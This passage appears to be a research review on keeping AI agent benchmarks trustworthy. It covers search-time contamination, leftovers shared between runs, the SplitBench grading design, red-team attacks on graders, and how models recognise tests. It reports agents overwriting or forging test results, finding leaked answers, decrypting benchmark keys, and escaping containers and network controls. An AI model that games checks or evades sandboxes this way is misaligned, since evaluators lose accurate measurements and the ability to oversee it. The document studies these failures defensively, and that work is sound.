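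Other evaluators have used narrower fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, that blocks code-hosting sites and hides test files. Blocking particular sites leaves more of the web available for legitimate use, but it depends on the evaluator knowing where the answers are.

### Answers on the open web

Evaluators cannot block the whole network when they are testing web research. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) studied three Perplexity search agents on three question-answering benchmarks and checked whether the agents had retrieved copies of the benchmarks from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The agents had done so on about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions, and on about 1% of questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers.

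Agents did better on the affected questions in Humanity's Last Exam than on the others, but the affected questions might have been easier. So Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. NIST cites this result, which applies only to the affected questions. Even if the drop was 15 percentage points, it would lower the score on the whole benchmark by only about half a point when 3% of questions are affected (0.03 × 15 = 0.45).

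Hugging Face was probably not the only source of benchmark answers. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with an unrestricted search. Some of the later pages may have reproduced or discussed the questions, but others may have had useful information unrelated to the benchmark.

In a follow-up, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six sets of medical questions and distinguished three kinds of exposure: a search result that pointed towards a benchmark, a page containing the question without its answer, and a page containing both. Only a page with the answer consistently helped. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, accuracy was 19% when the agent retrieved such a page and 79% one step later. Part of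 that rise is an artefact, because the evaluators counted agents that had not yet answered as wrong.

Their headline finding is that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4%. The figure comes from 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and it appears to be the difference between the main agent's accuracy on all of them (24.8%) and on the 77 with no sign of leakage (20.8%). That comparison assumes the two groups are equally difficult. The detector identified only three questions on which the agent retrieved an explicit answer, and these can add at most 2 points. The rest of the difference could come from weaker hints, or from the questions with no sign of leakage being harder.

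Finding answers also had little effect on the score of a much stronger agent. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, which left little room for improvement. The leak would matter more on a test where the model scored lower without search.

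Restricting an agent to reputable sources does not always prevent leakage. Valyu, another research agent, seems to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed. It visited no page with a leaked answer on the same 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed articles.

In these studies, agents mostly came across answers while researching a question. Anthropic's March 2026 account of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp describes a more deliberate search. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, after a long, unsuccessful search for one answer, the model suspected from the oddly specific question that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark, and obtained the encrypted answers from public sources. The means of decrypting them was also public. The model did this in two of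 1,266 tasks.

The model tried the same approach in another 16 tasks and failed for technical reasons. In four cases, it searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable response. Looking for a leak can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. Anthropic did not treat the behaviour as a security problem, because it had placed no restrictions on how the model could search.

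Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that an improved detector flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways while working as a team of agents. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still got eight of them right, and its score fell slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Anthropic applied a stricter rule to the single-agent version, marking three flagged answers wrong without rerunning the problems. Under that rule, the multi-agent score would have fallen by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. Rerunning the problems gives a better estimate of what the model can do, while marking the answers wrong removes every pass the agent obtained improperly. An evaluator should choose one rule and apply it to every system in a comparison.

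### What earlier runs leave behind

Evaluators usually run a task several times because agents behave differently between attempts. The standard statistics assume that these runs are independent, but leftovers can break that assumption. A file, a saved result or a running service from one attempt may help the next agent, as may even a list of approaches that did not work. Leftovers can also make every later attempt fail, for example by filling the disk.

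Restarting a container removes only what is inside it, so a shared disk, a package server or a store of downloaded files may survive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 passed notes between separate runs through shared infrastructure.

An evaluator cannot reset the public web. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a blog post about Anthropic's BrowseComp findings, points out that some commercial websites create a permanent page for each search query, so one agent's query can become a page that later agents find. One agent in Anthropic's tests correctly concluded that other AI agents had already searched for the same puzzle. These pages may reveal an earlier agent's guesses or how it broke the question down, and they accumulate with each evaluation. It is unclear whether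 they have helped any agent reach an answer.

Leftovers that contain answers make the average score too high. Even leftovers that help some runs and hurt others reduce how much an evaluator learns from each run, because the results tend to rise and fall together. Suppose there are n runs with equally variable results, and every pair of runs has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their average is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the runs were independent. The runs therefore carry as much information about the average as this number of independent ones:

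n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 runs and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the effective number of independent runs is 100 / 10.9, or about nine. The 0.1 is an illustrative value, and it is a fairly weak correlation. If half of all runs pass, learning that one run passed raises the chance that another did from 50% to 55%.

The loss of precision is still severe. For a pass rate of 50%, the standard error (the uncertainty in the average) is 5 percentage points with 100 independent runs. With a correlation of 0.1 between runs, it is about 16.5 points. An evaluator who assumed independence might report a difference between two models that chance could easily produce.

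Adding runs in the same shared environment barely helps. A thousand runs with this correlation estimate the average only as precisely as 9.9 independent runs would, and no number of runs can match more than ten (1/ρ). Extra runs also wouldn't correct an average that leaked answers had raised.

Separating the runs helps much more. Suppose the evaluator divides the 100 runs equally among ten environments that share nothing, so that the correlation of 0.1 applies only within each group of ten. Each group is then equivalent to 10 / 1.9, or about 5.3, independent runs, for a total of about 53. If every run has its own clean environment and nothing else connects them, all 100 count as independent runs.

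## Keeping the agent, the tests and the verdict apart

Clean environments stop one run from helping the next, but the evaluator still executes the agent's code at the end of most runs. Harbor can do this in a second container, outside the agent's workspace, but the code still runs beside the tests and their expected answers. In November 2026, Houlamy and colleagues presented SplitBench, a grading framework that separates running the tests from judging the results. Its design assumes that the agent's code controls everything in the environment where the tests run.

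### How SplitBench grades a task

The ABS task, in which slicing "abcdef" with a step of 2 must give "ace", goes through five steps.

1. When the agent finishes, SplitBench shuts down its environment and collects the changed files from the directories meant for the agent's work. Here it keeps the changes to the interpreter's source code and leaves behind test files and compiled programs.
2. It copies those files onto a clean image of the original task, builds the new interpreter and saves the result.
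3. For each test, or group of tests that belong together, it starts a fresh environment from the saved copy. It sends in the inputs, such as `"abcdef"[::2]`, without the expected results.
4. Inside that environment, a small program known as the adapter runs the interpreter on each input and returns whatever value comes out.
5. Outside, a trusted program known as the Oracle compares the returned value with the expected answer, "ace", and decides the verdict.

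An agent would gain nothing by replacing the download program in the Terminal-Bench task, because SplitBench does not collect the directory that contains it. Any processes the agent leaves running end when its environment does. In the task that requires one program to work in both Python and C, the Python run can no longer replace the C program, because the two runs use separate environments.

The agent's code could still take over the adapter and return anything. But a false report that every test passed has no effect, because the Oracle checks only values. To pass, the code would have to return "ace" for an expression it first receives during grading. If the tests are thorough, producing all the right values generally means solving the task.

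The returned data could also be used to attack the Oracle, so SplitBench accepts only one structured value, within a size limit and in a form that the task declares in advance. It also limits the Oracle's time and memory. Houlamy and colleagues added the memory limit after finding an Oracle that used a number from the agent's code to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory.

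Only the hidden test data and a random seed that the evaluator picks for each run have to stay secret. Where the original tests use random inputs, the Oracle generates them from this seed, so even an agent that has read all the grading code can't predict the inputs.

SplitBench makes one large exception to its rule against trusting reports. Most DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that existing features still work. Rewriting each one would have been a lot of work, so 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks rely on the original test runner's report for the regression tests. The Oracle still judges the requested feature by its values. An agent therefore could not pass just by forging the regression results, but it could add the feature, break something else and forge the results to hide the damage.

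### Lessons from programming contests

Programming contests faced this problem long before evaluations of AI agents did, because they run code from contestants who may want to cheat. *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (Forišek, 2006) urged organisers to design contest systems as they would any secure IT system. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) surveys the attacks that organisers have since had to deal with, many of them relevant to the International Olympiad in Informatics.

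Since 2010, contestants at the Olympiad have written functions that run in the same program as the organisers' checking code and interact with it. Mareš illustrates the danger with a guessing game. The checking code picks a secret number up to a million, and the solution may make at most 20 queries about whether the number is below some value. The checking code counts the queries in memory that the solution can also change. A solution could therefore restore an earlier state of the checking code to erase extra queries from the count.

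Organisers tried giving the checking code obscure internal names and marking genuine output with a secret string, but some contestants still cheated successfully. Mareš concludes that nobody can maintain a proper security boundary inside one process, and recommends checking answers outside the sandbox, through a narrow, well-defined interface. For a task like the guessing game, a separate checking process can exchange messages with the solution.

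SplitBench applies the same advice to agents, which leave behind a modified environment rather than the single program a contestant submits. SplitBench must first reduce that environment to a limited set of files.

Feedback in contests can also leak test data. Some contests report how much time and memory a program used on each hidden test, and a program can choose those amounts to send a message. In an example by Mareš, memory use carries 8 bits of information and running time another 5, so each submission can reveal 13 bits about each test. SplitBench sends grading results only to the evaluator, so the agent gets no feedback from them.

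### Converting existing benchmarks

To find out whether existing benchmarks could adopt this design, Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE. For each task, one instance of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the conversion and another looked for ways to break it. The agents converted 180 tasks, in a median of just under two hours each.

The reviewing agent asked for changes to 173 of the 180 conversions and found at least one security problem in 67. The median cost per task was about $10, estimated at Anthropic's public prices. On the same basis, all 180 conversions would have cost about $3,000, not counting the agents that coordinated the work or later changes to conversions when the rules changed.

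Before accepting a conversion, Houlamy and colleagues ran sample submissions through both SplitBench and the original grader. The reference solution had to pass both, and a submission that changed nothing had to fail both. Plausible wrong solutions had to get the same verdict from each, and attacks on the grading had to fail under SplitBench.

The original graders accepted 230 of these 429 attacks. SplitBench accepted none, but that is less impressive than it looks because a conversion had to reject the attacks before it was accepted. One that let an attack through would have gone back for repair.

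Agreement with the original graders is a fairer test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempted the tasks under both systems, and both graders judged each attempt's files. They agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). Most of the 18 disagreements were the cases described earlier, in which agents had changed the tests or the original grader had counted a crash as a pass. In one other case, the agent's program depended on timing and behaved differently between runs.

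The 98.7% slightly overstates agreement because it leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade after two conversions wrongly rejected a harmless type of file link. If these count as disagreements, the figure is 98.2% (1,356 / 1,381). The comparison also leaves out five tasks because their original tests check something that a copy of the files does not include, such as a server the agent left running.

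SplitBench did not make the tasks noticeably harder. Sonnet passed 121 and 120 tasks in two runs with the original graders, and 118 and 125 with SplitBench. GPT passed 142 in both runs with the original graders, and 140 and 134 with SplitBench. The 134 could be due to chance or to SplitBench's tighter network rules.

If the original tests are weak, both graders will accept the same bad work, so high agreement does not mean that either grader is right. The agents in this comparison were trying to solve the tasks, so the comparison provides little evidence about how SplitBench handles an agent that is trying to cheat.

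### Attacks on the converted tasks

Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to obtain a passing verdict on each task without solving it. The model attempted each task twice, once with a general description of SplitBench and once with the task's grading code as well. It never had the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, which left 307.

SplitBench rejected 243 of these and passed 64. Two agents classified the passes separately and disagreed about only one.

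| Why the attempt passed | Without grading code | With grading code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the conversion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weak tests in the original benchmark | 14 | 33 | 47 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers that were already public | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| All passes | 22 | 42 | 64 |
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 | 307 |

Weak tests explain nearly three-quarters of the passes. One Terminal-Bench task is to report the number of tokens in a dataset, but the test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. The attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. When Houlamy and colleagues gave the 47 submissions to the original graders, 40 also passed there, and the other seven failed for reasons unrelated to the attack.

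The weakness affected 29 of the 68 converted Terminal-Bench tasks (43%) but only 5 of the 112 from DeepSWE (4%). These are minimum figures, because the attacker had at most two attempts at each task. Access to the grading code helped the attacker find weak tests. Publishing that code may be safe for SplitBench's own defences, but it makes carelessly written tests easier to exploit.

Another 12 passes relied entirely on answers that the attacker remembered from training or found online. Houlamy and colleagues treat these passes as outside SplitBench's scope because it cannot hide benchmark material that is already public, but they are still false passes for anyone who uses the score.

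The three faked implementations show a limit of judging code by the values it returns. One task was to add rolling-window statistics to narwhals, a data library. The submission passed the work to pandas, another library that already had them. The Oracle received correct values, but it cannot check how they were produced. The adapter has to load the agent's code to run it, so the code can interfere with how the adapter gets its results.

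The two conversion errors were simple mistakes that the reviewing agent missed. A comment in the Oracle's code for the chess task contained the answer, and the converted version of a task about setting up a package server never checked the server. Houlamy and colleagues think a careful human reader would have noticed both errors, and they advise benchmark owners either to run a similar attack campaign or to have a person check each conversion.

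The researchers also used the model to attack the original graders, but its safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts. Of the 96 that finished, 71 passed without solving the task. When SplitBench graded the same 71 submissions, it rejected 55. The attacker had designed these submissions to fool the original graders, so the result shows which known attacks SplitBench stops but not how well it would resist new ones.

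### How much zero in 307 proves

None of the 307 attempts passed through a flaw in SplitBench, but this does not mean that the chance of such a pass is zero. Suppose each attempt independently has the same chance, p, of finding a flaw. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is then:

(1 − p)^n

The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no events in n attempts, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 307 attempts, the limit is about 3/307, or just under 1%.

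A 1% success rate would still matter if an agent could keep trying, because 100 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 63% of the time.

The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is probably untrue here because the 307 attempts include two on many of the tasks. The 168 attempts with grading code include only one per task, and they give a limit of 1.8%.

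A bigger problem is that all the attempts came from one model. The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often Claude Opus 5.5 would succeed under the same instructions, but that bound doesn't apply to a different or stronger attacker. Claude Opus 5.5 had also written and reviewed the conversions, so it could have missed the same flaw at every stage. The instructions ruled out some targets, including escape from the container and attacks on the network controls. Houlamy and colleagues reviewed the code for those parts but did not have the attacker test them.

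Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* how much the choice of attacker can matter. They used three models to attack 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in three conditions: the original shared container, a separate container for the grader, and the separate container after up to 15 rounds of automated attack and repair. The table gives the share of attempts that passed by cheating.

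| Attacker | Could read the grader? | Shared container | Separate container | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |

Opus 5 succeeded on the original tasks three times as often as Gemini when neither could read the grader. An evaluator who tested only with Gemini would have badly underestimated the exposure.

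The table also shows why SplitBench separates more than the containers. A second container more than halved Opus 5's success rate when the model could not read the grader, but made almost no difference when the model could. The submitted code and the tests still run together in the second container, so an attacker who knows what the tests rely on can tailor the submission to it. In one bug-fixing task, the submission could at first include its own tests. After that was fixed, it could interfere with a mathematics library that the new tests used to compare results.

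SplitBench passed 25% of the attempts by an attacker that had the grading code. This rate is only loosely comparable with the much higher 96% and 63%, because the tasks and attacking models were different. Zeng's attackers could also read the test scripts, which often contain expected answers, while SplitBench is designed to hide those answers from the attacker.

### Which isolation measures help

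Few evaluators will rebuild their benchmarks this way soon. Zheng and colleagues studied how well simpler measures work, using seven integrity dimensions, which are conditions that a run must meet for its score to be trustworthy.

| Dimension | Condition |
|---|---|
| I1: Observation | The agent cannot see protected information, such as hidden tests |
| I2: Authority | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the grader |
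| I3: Handoff | Only the files that the task declares pass from the agent to grading |
| I4: Reward provenance | The reported score comes from the trusted grader |
| I5: Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts, malformed output and skipped tests never count as passes |
| I6: Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers do not carry protected or stale information onwards |
| I7: Semantic adequacy | A pass means what the benchmark intends it to mean |

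A single exploit can break several of these conditions in turn. An agent might gain control of a file that the grader trusts (I2) and then use it to supply the score (I4).

Zheng and colleagues collected 419 cases of reward hacking, including failed attempts, from 178 task packages, mostly from Terminal-Bench 3. They asked whether each of six isolation measures, on its own, would have made the agent's route impossible. They credited a measure for a package on a given dimension only if it removed every route recorded there.

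| Measure on its own | Effect on the exposed packages |
|---|---|
| Run the grader in a separate environment | Removed 82–95% on each of I1 to I4, and some on I6 |
| Hide the grader's files until grading | Removed most of what a separate environment did on I1 |
| Make task files read-only | Removed about a third on I2 and narrowed some routes on I3 and I4 |
| Run the agent as an ordinary user | Removed about half on I1 and I2 |
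| Restrict system calls and special privileges | Removed about 2% |
| Block network access | Removed about 2% |

A separate environment was clearly the best single measure. Hiding the grader's files is much simpler and prevents most of the leaks on I1, because most came from files in the agent's environment.

Blocking the network had a tiny effect on these benchmarks because most exploits in this collection used something inside the environment. A block would have mattered far more in Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, where the public web was the main source of copied fixes.

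This study examined past routes without rerunning the agents with each measure in place. An agent that found one route closed might have found another. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, Opus 5 still cheated its way to a pass in 30% of attempts against a separate grader that it could not read, which suggests that this would often happen. The 82–95% therefore probably overestimates how much cheating a separate grader would prevent.

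None of the six measures affected failure handling (I5) or semantic adequacy (I7). Zheng and colleagues explain that both concern how the grader interprets a result, whereas isolation controls who can reach the grader. For example, a grader that counts a crash as a pass will still do so if it is moved to a separate machine.

Failure handling is easier to fix than test quality because a rule is enough, such as SplitBench's rule that a crash in the test environment counts as a failure. No similar rule can guarantee that a test captures the task.

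Some exploits also enter through the submission itself, which a separate grader has to accept. Zheng and colleagues describe a task that asks for a proof in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs mechanically. The agent's source file switched off part of the checking. The separate grader rebuilt the project from a clean copy, applied the agent's file as instructed and awarded full marks, because it relied on a check whose settings came from the agent.

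Another task required a program that plans movements for a two-legged robot. When the grader ran the submitted program, the program changed the grader's description of the robot so that the robot weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any movement acceptable. This probably would have been prevented if the program had returned only the planned movements and the grader had tested them elsewhere, on an unmodified description.

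### Why a stronger sandbox is not enough

A microVM is a small virtual machine that, unlike a container, has its own operating-system kernel, which makes it a stronger sandbox. Houlamy and colleagues argue that using one would not stop the attacks on grading, because those attacks do not involve escaping the sandbox.

The mechanism that enforces a boundary is separate from the policy that decides what goes inside it. When a SWE-bench patch adds a settings file and the test runner loads it, the benchmark has put the patch and the test runner inside the same boundary, so strengthening that boundary doesn't stop the patch from affecting the tests. Results from Zheng and colleagues support this, since restricting system calls and privileges reduced the number of exposed packages by only about 2%.

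The same problem applies to network access. SplitBench limits the agent to a list of sites, but its proxy checks only the destination of each connection, not the contents. An agent can still find a published solution on an allowed site or misuse the site in some other way. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents got past the network controls by exploiting weaknesses in a package service they were allowed to use.

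But a good policy also depends on a sound mechanism to enforce it. During the same incident, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape a container and take full control of the machine running it. SplitBench runs on Docker, a standard container system, so a similar escape would defeat every boundary it sets up. Houlamy and colleagues assume that evaluators keep the mechanism patched, and their design would also work with microVMs. The extra protection of microVMs seems worth having when testing agents with strong hacking skills, though it would not fix a badly arranged grader.

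### Shortcuts that separation cannot catch

Critics of a purely technical defence can fairly argue that isolation will never catch every shortcut, because a grader that judges results cannot detect how the agent obtained them. On this view, evaluators also need to give the agent clear instructions and review transcripts, and developers need to penalise cheating during training.

SplitBench's results support much of this argument. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to rewrite a COBOL program in Python. The attacker submitted a Python program that compiled and ran the original COBOL, and the outputs were correct. Forbidding this in the instructions would not stop an agent from doing it, but it would give a reviewer a clear reason to reject the work.

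Better tests are also needed. Buchanan and colleagues found Terminal-Bench tasks whose instructions did not match their tests, a fault that isolation would not have fixed. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions so that users can tell what they must redo after a change. If the maintainers fix a grader, for example to remove a reward hack, users need only regrade their saved attempts, but if the agent's environment changes, they must run the agents again.

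Stricter tests can also reject honest work. When Zeng and colleagues let their system repair graders without checking the repairs against legitimate solutions, Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts fell from 93% to 71%. With those checks, it fell only to 91%, but attackers who could read the grader also did slightly better.

Transcript review can catch problems that don't show in the result, such as the telecom agent downloading the correct groupings. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* requires a transcript for every passing attempt and gives a score of zero for reward hacking, such as finding a solution online.

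A language model can do some of this reviewing. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares several ways to detect cheating on programming tasks designed to make it easy. A language-model judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, while additional hidden tests helped very little. Cases are harder when people would also disagree about what counts as cheating.

False alarms become a problem when cheating is rare. Harbor's *rewardhackbench* tests such judges on 1,000 transcripts, only 154 of which are clean. Suppose a judge catches 95% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. With that mix, nearly all its alarms would be right. But if only 10 of 1,000 runs involved cheating, it would flag about 10 cheating runs and 50 honest ones, so about five out of six alarms would be wrong.

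This is one reason to have a person check before a score changes. Houlamy and colleagues add that the agent writes much of its own transcript and could mislead a monitor that reads it. They would keep the verdict separate and use transcript review to inform a human decision.

Training penalties are meant to make the model less inclined to cheat. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) tested them on Qwen3-4B, a small model, in a coding environment where it could overwrite the tests. *Steering RL Training*, a write-up of similar experiments, reports that interventions based on a perfectly accurate monitor prevented reward hacking without hurting coding performance. Less accurate monitors still reduced the cheating, but the models tended to become worse at coding.

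Outside experiments, developers rarely have a perfect monitor. An evaluator who tests another company's model also has no control over its training and usually cannot tell how well any penalties worked. Keeping the agent, the tests and the verdict apart remains useful because it does not depend on the agent behaving well. Instructions, transcript review and training can then address shortcuts that produce a correct-looking result.

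### Tasks that resist separation

SplitBench's design ruled out 14 of the 202 tasks that Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert. Five needed special privileges or access to system files, four set a speed target, three required a running process, and two left their results outside any directory that SplitBench could sensibly collect. Eight more tasks could not be converted for more practical reasons, including four that were too large and two whose reference solutions failed the benchmark's own tests.

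SplitBench cannot copy a running service as files. An evaluator could instead leave the service running and have a trusted program send it requests from outside. That would keep the verdict separate, but the service would not be running in a clean environment, so anything else the agent had left on the machine could help produce the replies.

When a task sets a speed target, the evaluator cannot trust a time measured inside the test environment, because the agent's code controls that environment. Timing from outside is safer but not exact. Mareš points out that programs running at the same time compete for memory and the processor's cache, which can slow down a good solution.

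Zeng and colleagues tried outside timing on 53 KernelBench tasks, which ask an agent to write fast programs for graphics processors. Outside timing and a separate grader together cut Opus 5's cheating from 93% of attempts to 3% when the model could not read the grader, but only to 92% when it could. The two measures therefore blocked the more obvious attacks but did not make the tasks safe against an informed attacker.

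Some tasks are about how a program runs rather than what it produces. One DeepSWE task requires the agent to limit a program's memory use, and the original test relies partly on a line of statistics that the program prints about itself. In the attack on SplitBench, the submission printed false statistics and left its memory use unlimited. Checking the real figure would require a measurement that the program can't control.

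The result of a browser or desktop task is often the state of a running system, which SplitBench cannot yet grade. The share of tasks that resist separation is therefore probably higher among these tasks than the 7% in these two coding benchmarks.

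## How well models recognise a test

A design like SplitBench can stop an agent from altering its score, but not from recognising a test. How much this matters depends partly on how well models can tell tests from real use. Recent models perform well above chance at this, though the figures depend heavily on how researchers measure it.

### What gives a test away

Even an explicit cue can reveal a test to one model and not another. One task in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, asks for a profit-and-loss model in Excel, and its instructions state that evaluators will grade the final message. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed this task to three models and asked whether it came from a benchmark or from real use. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded from the grading notice that it came from a benchmark. GPT-5.4 judged it to be real work, reasoning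 that real workflows also include review criteria.

The wording of a task can also reveal that it is a test. Benchmark tasks tend to be complete and tidy, while real users write informally and add things as they go. Some of the questions Li and colleagues asked models concern cues of this kind, such as whether the person asking seems to already know the right answer, or whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone.

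Implausible stakes are another cue. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, the model's clearest remarks about testing came mainly in two kinds of scenario. Some were extreme, such as one in which the model learned that a misaligned AI had stolen it. Others contained hints of a test, such as a statement that someone was checking whether the model underperformed on purpose.

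Simulated environments are hard to make convincing. In some of Anthropic's automated audits, a second model plays the user and invents the output of every tool. Others use real tools in a sandbox, but Anthropic lists flaws in these sandboxes as a possible blind spot, because they can reveal the test to the model and change its behaviour. For instance, a simulated company might have only five emails on its server, all about the dilemma under test. For this reason, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* added changes in January 2026 to make its simulated audits more realistic.

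A model may also know a particular benchmark from its training data and recognise its format or style of question, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026).

### Ability, speech and internal signals

"Evaluation awareness" can refer to an ability, a habit or an internal signal, and each needs its own measurement. A model has the ability if it can tell tests from real use when asked. It has the habit if it mentions the possibility of a test unprompted, in its reasoning or answer, and researchers call this verbalised or spoken awareness. The internal signal is a difference in the model's activations between tests and real use, which may be present even when the model writes nothing about it.

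Awareness of a test is easiest to observe when a model states it, but a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it cannot recognise one. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming. Models without a reasoning mode did so in under 1% of runs, but they did not obviously behave as though they were unaware of the test, and they may have had nowhere to write out such reasoning.

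### Asking models about transcripts

To measure how well a model recognises a test, a researcher shows it a finished transcript and asks whether it came from an evaluation or from deployment, meaning real use. The researcher asks the question in several wordings, scores each "evaluation" answer as 1 and each "deployment" answer as 0, and averages the scores. If four of five answers are "evaluation", the transcript's score is 0.8.

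The researcher scores many transcripts of both kinds and then calculates the AUROC, the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random deployment transcript. A tie counts as half. Suppose there are three evaluation transcripts, with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and three deployment transcripts, with scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.0. That makes nine pairs:

| | Deployment, 0.6 | Deployment, 0.4 | Deployment, 0.0 |
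|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation, 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation, 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The evaluation transcript wins seven pairs and ties one, so the AUROC is 7.5 / 9, or about 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure the share of transcripts that the model labels correctly. A model that gave every evaluation transcript a score of 1.0 and every deployment transcript 0.8 would have a perfect AUROC, even though it rated real use as probably a test.

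In 2025, Needham and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise a test, in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. According to Li and colleagues, the study tested nine frontier models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. AUROC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, which may simply contain more cues because they show files, commands and tool output as well as conversation.

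### EvalDetectBench

Li and colleagues, who work at LASR Labs and AISI, updated this method in 2026. Their collection has 746 transcripts, of which 413 come from 29 benchmarks on subjects such as coding, cybersecurity, honesty and resistance to harmful requests. The other 333 represent deployment and come from public sources, including coding sessions users published and chats they shared online.

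Twelve models acted as judges, reading the transcripts and answering the questions. Each scored well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

| Judges | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Open-weight: DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 | 0.78 to 0.81 |

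The mix of transcripts could explain a small part of this performance. About 76% of the evaluation transcripts are chats rather than agentic sessions, compared with 56% of the deployment transcripts. Labelling every chat a test and every agentic session real would therefore score about 0.60, and all twelve judges did much better.

The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families, those whose developers do not release the weights. The trend is clearest for Google, whose two models are both from its Pro line. Anthropic's figures mostly compare Haiku, an older and smaller model, with two larger ones released in the same month as each other, so size as well as age may explain the difference. No judge in the study is newer than March 2026, and today's strongest models may do better.

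Judges could also recognise a benchmark and still regard the task as practical. On tasks from GDPval and a small version of SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the motivation was to measure the model's performance. When asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from real use, it usually chose the benchmark. Both answers make sense for SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs in a test format. The same model can therefore look almost completely aware or almost completely unaware, depending on which question it is asked.

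### Choosing the questions

Needham and colleagues selected five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues suspected this put other models at a disadvantage, so they wrote a pool of 20 questions and chose a separate set for each judge. They set aside a fifth of the transcripts, tried every combination of up to five questions on them, and kept the one with the highest AUROC.

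There are 21,699 such combinations, so the one that scores best on a small sample could owe much of its score to luck. Li and colleagues checked for this with four models on transcripts that were not used in the selection. Sets of about four or five questions did at least as well as the fixed set for three of the models, and roughly as well for GPT-5.4.

Choosing questions separately for each model raised AUROC by up to 0.08 across the six closed models for which the comparison is reported, though three of the six gained nothing. The gains still matter, because the weakest and strongest judges differ by only 0.13. An evaluator who used one fixed set of questions might conclude that a model was worse at recognising tests when it had only responded badly to those questions.

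### Who wrote the transcript

The other correction concerns the deployment transcripts, which contain answers from many different models. Li and colleagues had each of six models judge about 50 real coding sessions written by each of the six, itself included. Because every session was real, an ideal judge would have given them all a score of zero.

Sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.41 on average, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. Every judge, including those from other companies, rated Opus 4.5's sessions the most like deployment. Which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in scores. It would have explained none if the judges had responded only to whether the session was real.

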